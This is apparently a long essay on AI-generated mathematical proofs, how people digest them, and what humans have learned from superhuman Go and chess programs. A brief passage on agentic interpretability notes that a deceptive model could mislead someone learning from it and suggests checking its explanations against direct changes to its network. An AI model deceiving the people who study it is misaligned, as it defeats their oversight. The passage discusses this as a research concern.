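On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written for people to read, without using AI. An expert had already been reading it for months. About ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated it into Lean and, as McBurnett recounts, found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the draft doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

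### How the proof became shorter

The day after the release, Rubinstein posted a guide to the proof, which he had written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, posted a day later, had 265 pages. The guide covers only the original zeta function, and it shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, which it leaves unproved. A reader can see how the argument ends and where the difficulty lies, but has to rely on the computer for the central part.

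On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check, including tests with six different kernels. If someone spent ten seconds on each line, the reading times would be roughly as follows:

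| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 47,000 hours |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 830 hours |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 210 hours |

At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, reading the original would take more than 20 years and the compact edition about five weeks. The estimate for the compact edition is too low, though, because a writer trying to save lines can pack several steps into one, and a dense line may take far longer than ten seconds. The readable edition might therefore be quicker to understand even though it is four times as long. Someone could also read every line without understanding the proof. Even so, the rewriting took five days and showed that at least 98% of the original length was unnecessary.

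### Progress in understanding it

McBurnett lists several aids to understanding that people had produced by 30 November. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola, of Arizona State University, directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that specifies which steps are still taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument with links to the Lean code. The company Axiom extended the method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems.

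Someone who understands a method should be able to use it on a neighbouring problem, as Axiom's extension does. But Axiom is an AI start-up, so the extension may show only that AI can adapt the method. The written accounts are better evidence of what people understand, though none is yet a complete proof that a person can read from start to finish. Interest is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

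Mathematicians have so far found familiar material in an unfamiliar combination. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. According to Zador, mathematicians have not yet found any new kind of mathematics in it.

Zador also tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields, which he had defined by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread as widely as if they were divided evenly among 12 fields. In 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields. Both figures are higher than those for the other four proofs, which are an AI proof about fluid flow and three proofs by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

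These numbers are rough. Zador is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically by the names of the files and the results in them. He sorted two of the five proofs even more crudely than the rest. Five proofs, only two of them by AI, are also too few to show whether the breadth comes from the AI or from the subject. If the map is roughly right, though, very few people know enough to follow the whole proof, and understanding it will take a team.

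### The Jacobian counterexample and other easier cases

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. If such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, the conjecture predicts that it never sends any two points to the same place. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a map of three-dimensional space that breaks this rule. The third of its three formulas is

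2x − 3x²y − x³z

This equals 0 at the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Each of the other two formulas also has the same value at all three points, so the map sends all three to the same point. Another short calculation shows that the map never sends neighbouring points to the same point.

Anyone who knows some algebra can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in minutes, but Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it looked like "a massive miracle". Each of the three formulas in a map of this kind has up to 120 coefficients to choose, or 360 in all, and as many as 1,329 other coefficients have to cancel out for the example to work. Soon afterwards somebody explained it geometrically. Tao then rewrote the explanation with little advanced geometry and as few coincidences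 as possible, though a few remarkable ones remained. All of this took weeks at most. A counterexample to the HRT conjecture, which is about shifting a function in time and in frequency, was harder to explain, and *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) offers only a partial explanation.

AI also produced several results about the equations of fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that this can happen if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, and released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released similar results for other fluid equations. Tao (2026) wrote that the pair had used AI heavily but had spent weeks reworking its arguments, and that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas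 to him by phone. Two other mathematicians had developed the strategy, which is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each new set of ripples until those ripples dominate the flow.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that an ideal, frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force, which came with a paper that people could read. Next was Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same result for Navier–Stokes. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. In the proof, a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a further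 argument turns this into an exact solution. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

Alpöge worked on all three, and AI did much of the work each time, so neither fact explains the ranking. The effort people had already put into writing the argument for others explains part of it, and the subject may too.

### From a first proof to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages that a result has to pass through before it becomes a full part of mathematics:

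1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies that it is correct.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. The community accepts it, which means that referees and other experts absorb the result and begin to use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the standard theory, usually with a better proof than the first one, and teachers pass it on to students.

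Digestion happens in the last three stages. AI has greatly accelerated proof generation, and Lean has made verification nearly automatic. The Riemann proof passed the second stage in a day, and two weeks later it was still in the third. Tao thinks that authors and their tools can encourage acceptance but cannot force it, and that the final stage is the slowest and most valuable. AI also depends on that final stage, because models learn mathematics from the textbooks and theories that people have refined over centuries.

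If proofs arrive faster than people can digest them, a backlog will build up at every stage. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". It had already begun when he wrote about it in August. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

Better writing by AI would help, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too polished. If every step looks equally easy, the proof is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard usually show, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily with his papers.

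### Why AI proofs are often long

Besides definitions, mathematicians use lemmas to shorten proofs. A lemma is an intermediate result that they prove once and then cite by name. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, and each after the first uses the one before it twice. The mathematician writes ten short arguments, but if each citation were replaced by the full argument, the first lemma's argument would appear 512 times.

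AI systems do less than people to avoid repetition in their proofs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of Lean proofs with Mathlib, which people wrote. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece appeared only once, then measured how much of that saving the proof had made. The figure was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib. Among proofs that did not use Lean's automatic tools, it was 55% for OpenAI's and 86% for Mathlib. Intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

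The comparison is a little unfair, because Mathlib is a carefully edited library and OpenAI's proofs are closer to first drafts. Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation. But the results fit what happened to the Riemann proof, where rewriting removed most of the length without changing the theorems.

An experiment with Euclid's *Elements* suggests another reason why AI proofs can be hard to read. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to prove all 465 of Euclid's propositions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and a list of what it could cite, including Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and the earlier propositions.

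The researchers then compared which items each proof cited. They measured overlap as the number of items two proofs share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two proofs cite five items each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average was 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.37 between those runs and the human proofs. The other two models' proofs were also generally closer to Opus's than to the human ones, so the similarity was not limited to repeated runs of a single model, where one would expect it.

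The models tended to start from definitions and basic assumptions, which made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% of those in the human proofs. For Proposition 5.18, the human proof cites three earlier theorems. Opus argued from the definition of proportion instead, so the two proofs had no citations in common. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. As a result, readers have to follow steps that a familiar theorem would have let them skip.

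The low overlap exaggerates how differently the models reasoned. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same path as the human one and differed only in how much detail they cited. Another 27% took a different route, and that share rose with difficulty, from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar trend. Fable 5.1 took a different route in only 34 of 465 proofs, too few to show a reliable trend. The experiment used a single set of human proofs, so we don't know how much two human authors would have differed. Euclid's geometry is also very different from modern research, so the trend may not hold there. If it does, AI proofs would be least familiar on the problems where people most need help.

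### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Most people who want to understand an AI proof will read a written version, which a Lean check may not cover. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the original formula equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. When they asked the model to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

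Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper uses information about one function to control how sharply another can vary. The lemma needs four extra derivatives of the first function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't rely on it to guarantee the paper's argument.

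The Riemann proof at first had no written version that could differ from its Lean code. Each new guide to the proof might describe an argument that the code does not contain. Authors can reduce this risk by linking each step to the code, as Naskręcki's map does, but somebody still has to check that the two match.

### What mathematicians want from proofs

Many mathematicians reacted to the year's results with dismay, though few doubted them. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that about 8,000 people had endorsed the statement by late September. The Leiden Declaration, published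 in June by mathematicians and others, likewise holds that a proof should provide both certainty and understanding. It asks authors to disclose their use of AI, trace the sources of the AI's ideas, and keep credit and responsibility with people.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why an answer alone is worth less than it seems. Programmers call work they put off by taking a shortcut "technical debt". Cohn applies the term to AI solutions that are correct but messy and poorly explained, because other people are left with the hard work of making sense of them. People who lack understanding also don't know which question to ask next, so they can't simply ask AI for the answers they need. Tao (2026) had raised a related worry shortly before OpenAI's announcement. A solution to the Navier–Stokes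 problem would hardly change weather forecasting. The problem is valuable mainly because work on it leads to new ideas, and an AI solution that people don't understand could spoil it for that purpose.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and deny that such an answer is a full solution. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, share and build on. The two usually came together in the past, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI has separated them. After the Riemann announcement, they added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people can check a traditional proof for themselves, without trusting anybody.

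This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Whether or not people call Alpöge's files a proof, the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can rely on it. If a proof had to be intelligible, the same files could become one later, once somebody understood them. The point about trust is more substantial. A mathematician who accepts the theorem today is trusting several computer programs, which are probably more reliable than a human referee, but the mathematician doesn't learn from them why the theorem is true.

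Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete even if Lean has verified it. This would give authors a strong reason to explain their proofs. Applied strictly, it would also have kept the Riemann proof out of the journals in November, when other people could start shortening and explaining it because the files were public. But the rule applies only to journals, so people could still release their code.

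Others expect people to understand the proofs later, with AI doing much of the work. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch, who imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that suits people, with mathematicians as its interpreters. (Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic.) They tell young mathematicians that there is "no race with AI to win". In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao invited people to try using AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

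Weinreich doubts that digesting a result can take the place of discovering it. He points out that Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample itself reported ideas that AI had generated, and compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without thinking of a single move. Weinreich also argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves. The chess comparison seems too harsh, because the novice learns nothing about chess and would lose the next game, whereas someone who has worked through an explanation can use it elsewhere, whoever thought of it first. But if AI also writes the explanation and people merely pass it on, he is right that they have gained very little.

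### Whether these proofs reveal a ceiling

The evidence from these cases differs for the two halves of the glass-ceiling worry. People have clearly lost ground in creating mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Aaronson wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. "Forevermore" is a prediction, but it's hard to name a kind of theorem that AI could not soon attempt.

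Nothing in these cases suggests a permanent limit on human understanding. People understood the Jacobian counterexample within weeks. They still mostly don't understand the Riemann proof, but it is only two weeks old. People have also failed to understand each other's work for much longer. Cohn mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which most experts still could not follow or accept more than a decade after it appeared.

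The Riemann proof also seems hard to understand because of its length and breadth, not because it contains an idea that human minds cannot hold. Tao had expected the problem to need a new type of mathematics, and so far nobody has found any in the proof. Alpöge takes the difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, which somebody may yet find. This fits the view that people are more likely to run out of time than to meet an idea they are incapable of understanding.

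The evidence is limited because all these results answer questions that people had asked, in terms that people had defined, and the models learned their mathematics from human writing. An AI that spent years choosing its own questions and building theories on its own definitions might produce something much harder to understand. The cases also can't show how well people would understand such proofs without AI, since AI helped write nearly every explanation of the Riemann proof.

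The amount of new mathematics may cause trouble before its difficulty does. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt each. If each result took one expert a month to digest, the batch would occupy 377 experts for a month. If a batch that size arrived every week, keeping up would take about 1,600 experts working on nothing else. Weekly batches ten times larger would take about 16,000, twice the number of people who had endorsed the medallists' statement by late September.

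## What people have learned from systems better than themselves

Go and chess players have lived with superhuman programs for much longer than mathematicians have. Their games are also easier to study than proofs, because a program can score every move. Researchers can measure whether people's play has improved and test whether a player has grasped an idea or only copied a move. Other researchers have run experiments in which a machine explains a strategy to beginners. This work addresses whether people can learn at least part of a superhuman skill from the system that has it.

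### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Go players learn as children to play that type of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move is now an accepted part of Go. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own. According to Silver, top professionals now study and play the new sequences.

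Adopting a new opening could be pure imitation. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for something more in 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after KataGo's own choice. Their measure of quality was

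quality = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

By this measure, professional play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016. It improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017, and other research groups have confirmed the rise. Shin and colleagues compared the same players before and after, and found that a typical move improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

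Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game on record. After 2016, this move began to come sooner, even though a growing stock of recorded games should push it later. These new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

If players had simply learned the programs' favourite moves by heart, that might explain the whole improvement. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

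- They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left every recorded sequence, so nobody could have memorised the right reply, yet moves 21 to 50 had also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no help. Those had improved as well.
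- They counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records from before 2016, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Rote copying therefore can't be the whole explanation. But a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may match its second, or another program's first choice. Players may also have picked up general habits, such as a shape that usually works, without knowing why it works. The study had no group of professionals who never used AI, so other causes are possible, though it is hard to think of another reason why a 66-year plateau ended just then. The records stop in 2021, too early to show whether the gains lasted.

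### Ideas taken from inside AlphaZero

Go players chose for themselves what to learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched inside a chess program for concepts that people lacked, then tried to teach them. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still identify many human chess concepts in its neural network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts beyond these.

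AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took a continuation that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected. They recorded the network's internal activity at each move of both, as a long list of numbers, and looked for a set of weights, v, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

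z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers at move t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected one. To calculate v·z, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so a concept depends on only a few numbers. Suppose each list had three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives 5 for the preferred continuation and 3 for the rejected one, so the second number might represent something AlphaZero's play tends to increase. The real lists have 16,384 numbers in one of the two layers the researchers used.

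Researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher in Elo, the usual chess rating system, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one.

Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, and for comparison they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A second test kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games described more accurately than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2%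 of the candidates passed both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

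| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which invites Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before study and two afterwards.

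All four players improved, but the sample was small. Of the 13 concepts tested, the players did better on eight after studying them, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues calculate that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder test is less decisive. If study made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts that changed would show a rise about once in 18 tries.

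A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the pupil network did, so some of their improvement may have come from getting used to looking for strange moves rather than from learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but add that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that the best players can learn some of what AlphaZero's network contains, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

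It is also unclear how well anyone understood what the players had learned. One sign of understanding an idea is being able to apply it to new cases, which the players did about half the time. Another is being able to explain it, but even the researchers found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, and they admit that the link between two puzzles on the same concept may not be obvious.

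### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

The grandmasters saw moves without any explanation in words. In 1988, the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning based partly on whether a machine's explanations teach people anything. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes the standard's three levels. A "weak" learning system improves its own performance from data. A "strong" one also expresses what it has learned in a form that people can understand. An "ultra-strong" one also teaches people to perform better.

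Later researchers made the top level measurable. They compare two groups on new cases:

effect = average score of people who studied the machine's explanation − average score of people who studied only the examples

The second group is essential because people also learn from examples without help. The system may qualify as ultra-strong if its explanation has a positive effect, but a negative effect means people would have been better off without the explanation.

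*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that a program's explanations could help or hinder people learning a game. The game was noughts and crosses, disguised so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into words and pictures.

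One rule covers positions where a player can win in two moves. The player should make two "pairs" at once, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty, and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The rule for winning in three moves contains this one. The player first makes a single pair, which the opponent must block, choosing it so that the two-pair rule applies on the next turn.

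People who received short explanations that were easy to apply did significantly better than those who taught themselves. People whose explanations were too complex did significantly worse than if they had received none. Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first concerns how many possible sets of rules a learner has to choose between. In their model, this number is

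mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

for n rules, with m templates for a rule, p basic concepts and up to j conditions in each rule. Four templates, three concepts and two conditions allow 4 × 3³ = 108 single rules, but 108² = 11,664 sets of two. Adding a rule therefore makes the learner's task many times harder. The second limit is the mental effort of using the rules. If following the explanation takes as much effort as working out the answer directly, it doesn't help.

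Good teaching can make a difficult idea understandable by breaking it into pieces. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), beginners who learned concepts in order of increasing complexity later rediscovered a "divide and conquer" sorting method, which splits a long list in half, sorts each half and merges the results.

Experts had written the templates for these explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the experts with language models. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the possible locations of the fault. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives only about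 0.54 bits.

The trial compared 40 people who taught themselves, 62 who read AI-written explanations and 42 who read short explanations by experts. Everyone then worked on new circuits, looked for a blockage in water pipes and looked for a number in an ordered list, three problems with the same structure. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them, even though AI judges had rated the AI-written explanations highly, above the hand-written templates of earlier studies. An exploratory subgroup analysis suggested that the experts' explanations helped people who had started well, at least with circuits, and that the AI-written ones did not. Because the analysis was exploratory, that result needs repeating.

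The language models in this trial date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may explain better. People already knew the strategy of halving the possibilities, so the trial tests how well a machine can teach, not whether it can pass on superhuman knowledge. Its most useful finding may be that the judges did not mark explanations down for being too complex for the task, and gave high scores to some that ignored the structure of the circuit, a flaw that the human experts had to catch. If an AI company used other models' grades to improve its models' explanations, it could end up with explanations that score well but don't help people learn.

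### Teaching by conversation

Unlike a written explanation, a language model can find out what a particular person doesn't know. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability in interpretability research, which tries to work out how AI systems produce their results, usually by inspecting their internal workings. In "agentic" interpretability, the model helps by conversing with a person over many turns, keeping track of what that person understands, and offering unrequested clarifications, so that the person gradually builds an accurate picture of the model.

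They imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. If it detected that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvring, it could introduce one of its own concepts under a made-up name, set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. Matching the puzzles to the player follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. The made-up name draws on earlier work by Hewitt and others, who added new words to a language model's vocabulary for concepts that no human word quite matches. Such words might have helped with the unnamed concepts the grandmasters studied.

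The talking AlphaZero has only been proposed, not built. It would be hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could replace human learners in these evaluations to some extent, but they want to keep testing what people can do. The circuit trial is a good reason to rely on the human tests.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a test of whether people learn from using AI to check claims. Some participants would see the AI's verdict and explanation before making their own judgement, while others would practise on similar claims without AI. Everyone would later judge new claims without AI. The practice group is important because people might learn more from practising than from spending the same time with an AI. Testing everyone without AI also helps separate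 learning from teamwork, since a person who does well only while the AI is present, like a member of a human–computer chess team, may have learned nothing.

### Explanations that are false or too simple

An explanation can be fluent and convincing without describing how the system reached its decision. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Explaining a move by control of the centre might therefore describe an early step in the calculation and miss what decided the move. The drop shows that human terms may fit a strong system badly. It does not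 prove that the deeper layers contain ideas foreign to humans, because a network can discard information it has already used.

Kim and colleagues accept that conversation can miss important behaviour and that a deceptive model could mislead the person learning from it. When safety is at stake, they think inspecting the network directly may be better. They also suggest combining the two by asking a model to explain itself while researchers alter parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A model that lied would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see.

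A false account of the program's reasons matters less to someone who only wants to learn chess, because people can understand a discovery without knowing how the system reached it. Anyone can test the explanation of the bishop's detour by putting the pawn back and seeing that the queen sacrifice fails. If the explanation were wrong about chess, a student who relied on it would start making mistakes in new positions.

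Oversimplification is the greater problem for teaching. Chess players have long known that provoking a weakness can be useful. AlphaZero's advantage is recognising the unusual positions where this justifies a queen sacrifice, and a one-line rule leaves that out. A rule that listed every relevant condition might be accurate but too complex to use, like the explanations that made people worse at the island game. Chess teachers deal with this by setting many examples, and the grandmasters learned the same way. Examples can convey a skill that nobody can put into words, but they take a lot of the pupil's time and work only where somebody can supply plenty of cases with known answers.

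### How much of the lead the learners closed

People who learn better moves from a machine can still play far worse than it does. AlphaZero scores 100% on the chess puzzles because its own moves were the answers. The grandmasters went from 25% to 47%, closing about three-tenths of the gap, and still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles. That rough figure applies only to concepts that had passed a test of teachability. For Go, Shin and colleagues measured how much professionals improved, but not how far they remained behind. Neither study had the players face the program afterwards to see whether they had become harder to beat.

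Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman skill: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning about familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. People can be taught the last two, but not the first. A grandmaster who has fully absorbed one of AlphaZero's ideas still has to examine continuations one at a time, at human speed, and will overlook things that the program's search finds. Because the program has this advantage in speed, losing to it does not show that its ideas are beyond human understanding.

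Games also make learning unusually easy. The rules never change, and a player can get a program's answer about any position in seconds. Someone learning biology from an AI might wait months for an experiment to show whether an idea works. The grandmasters were also among the best players alive, and Schut and colleagues suspect that other people would need different teaching methods.

The successes so far show that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but the studies were not designed to find knowledge that people can't learn. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of AlphaZero's candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw them. Many of these were probably familiar or too narrow to matter. Others may have been new and useful but too hard for the pupil network to learn from a few examples. If there is a limit to what people can learn about chess, those concepts are the most likely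 to reveal it. A grandmaster could spend a year studying a handful of them with the best help available, but no published experiment has tried this.

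## When a human partner still adds something

People who can learn only part of what a superhuman system knows may still be able to work with it and contribute something it lacks. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described such a partnership before the necessary computers existed. He accepted that machines alone might lead most thinking in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to build the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

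In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. In one case he needed several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, then a few seconds to see what they meant. He expected computers to take over the preparation. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", form hypotheses, judge results and deal with rare situations that no program covered. He contrasted this with systems that designers had hoped to automate fully, where people do only the jobs that proved too hard for the machine. In *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reads the partnership as a stage that may be temporary but could last long enough to be worth planning for.

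Whether that stage is over in a field depends on complementarity, which means a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

### Combining two estimates

A person can be worse than a machine and still improve its answers. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a number, such as next year's inflation, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let h be the typical size of the human's errors, a the typical size of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. If r is 0, the two sets of errors are unrelated. If r is 1, they always rise and fall together. The economists J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger worked out the best way to combine two such forecasts in 1969, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. The human's estimate should get the weight

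w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

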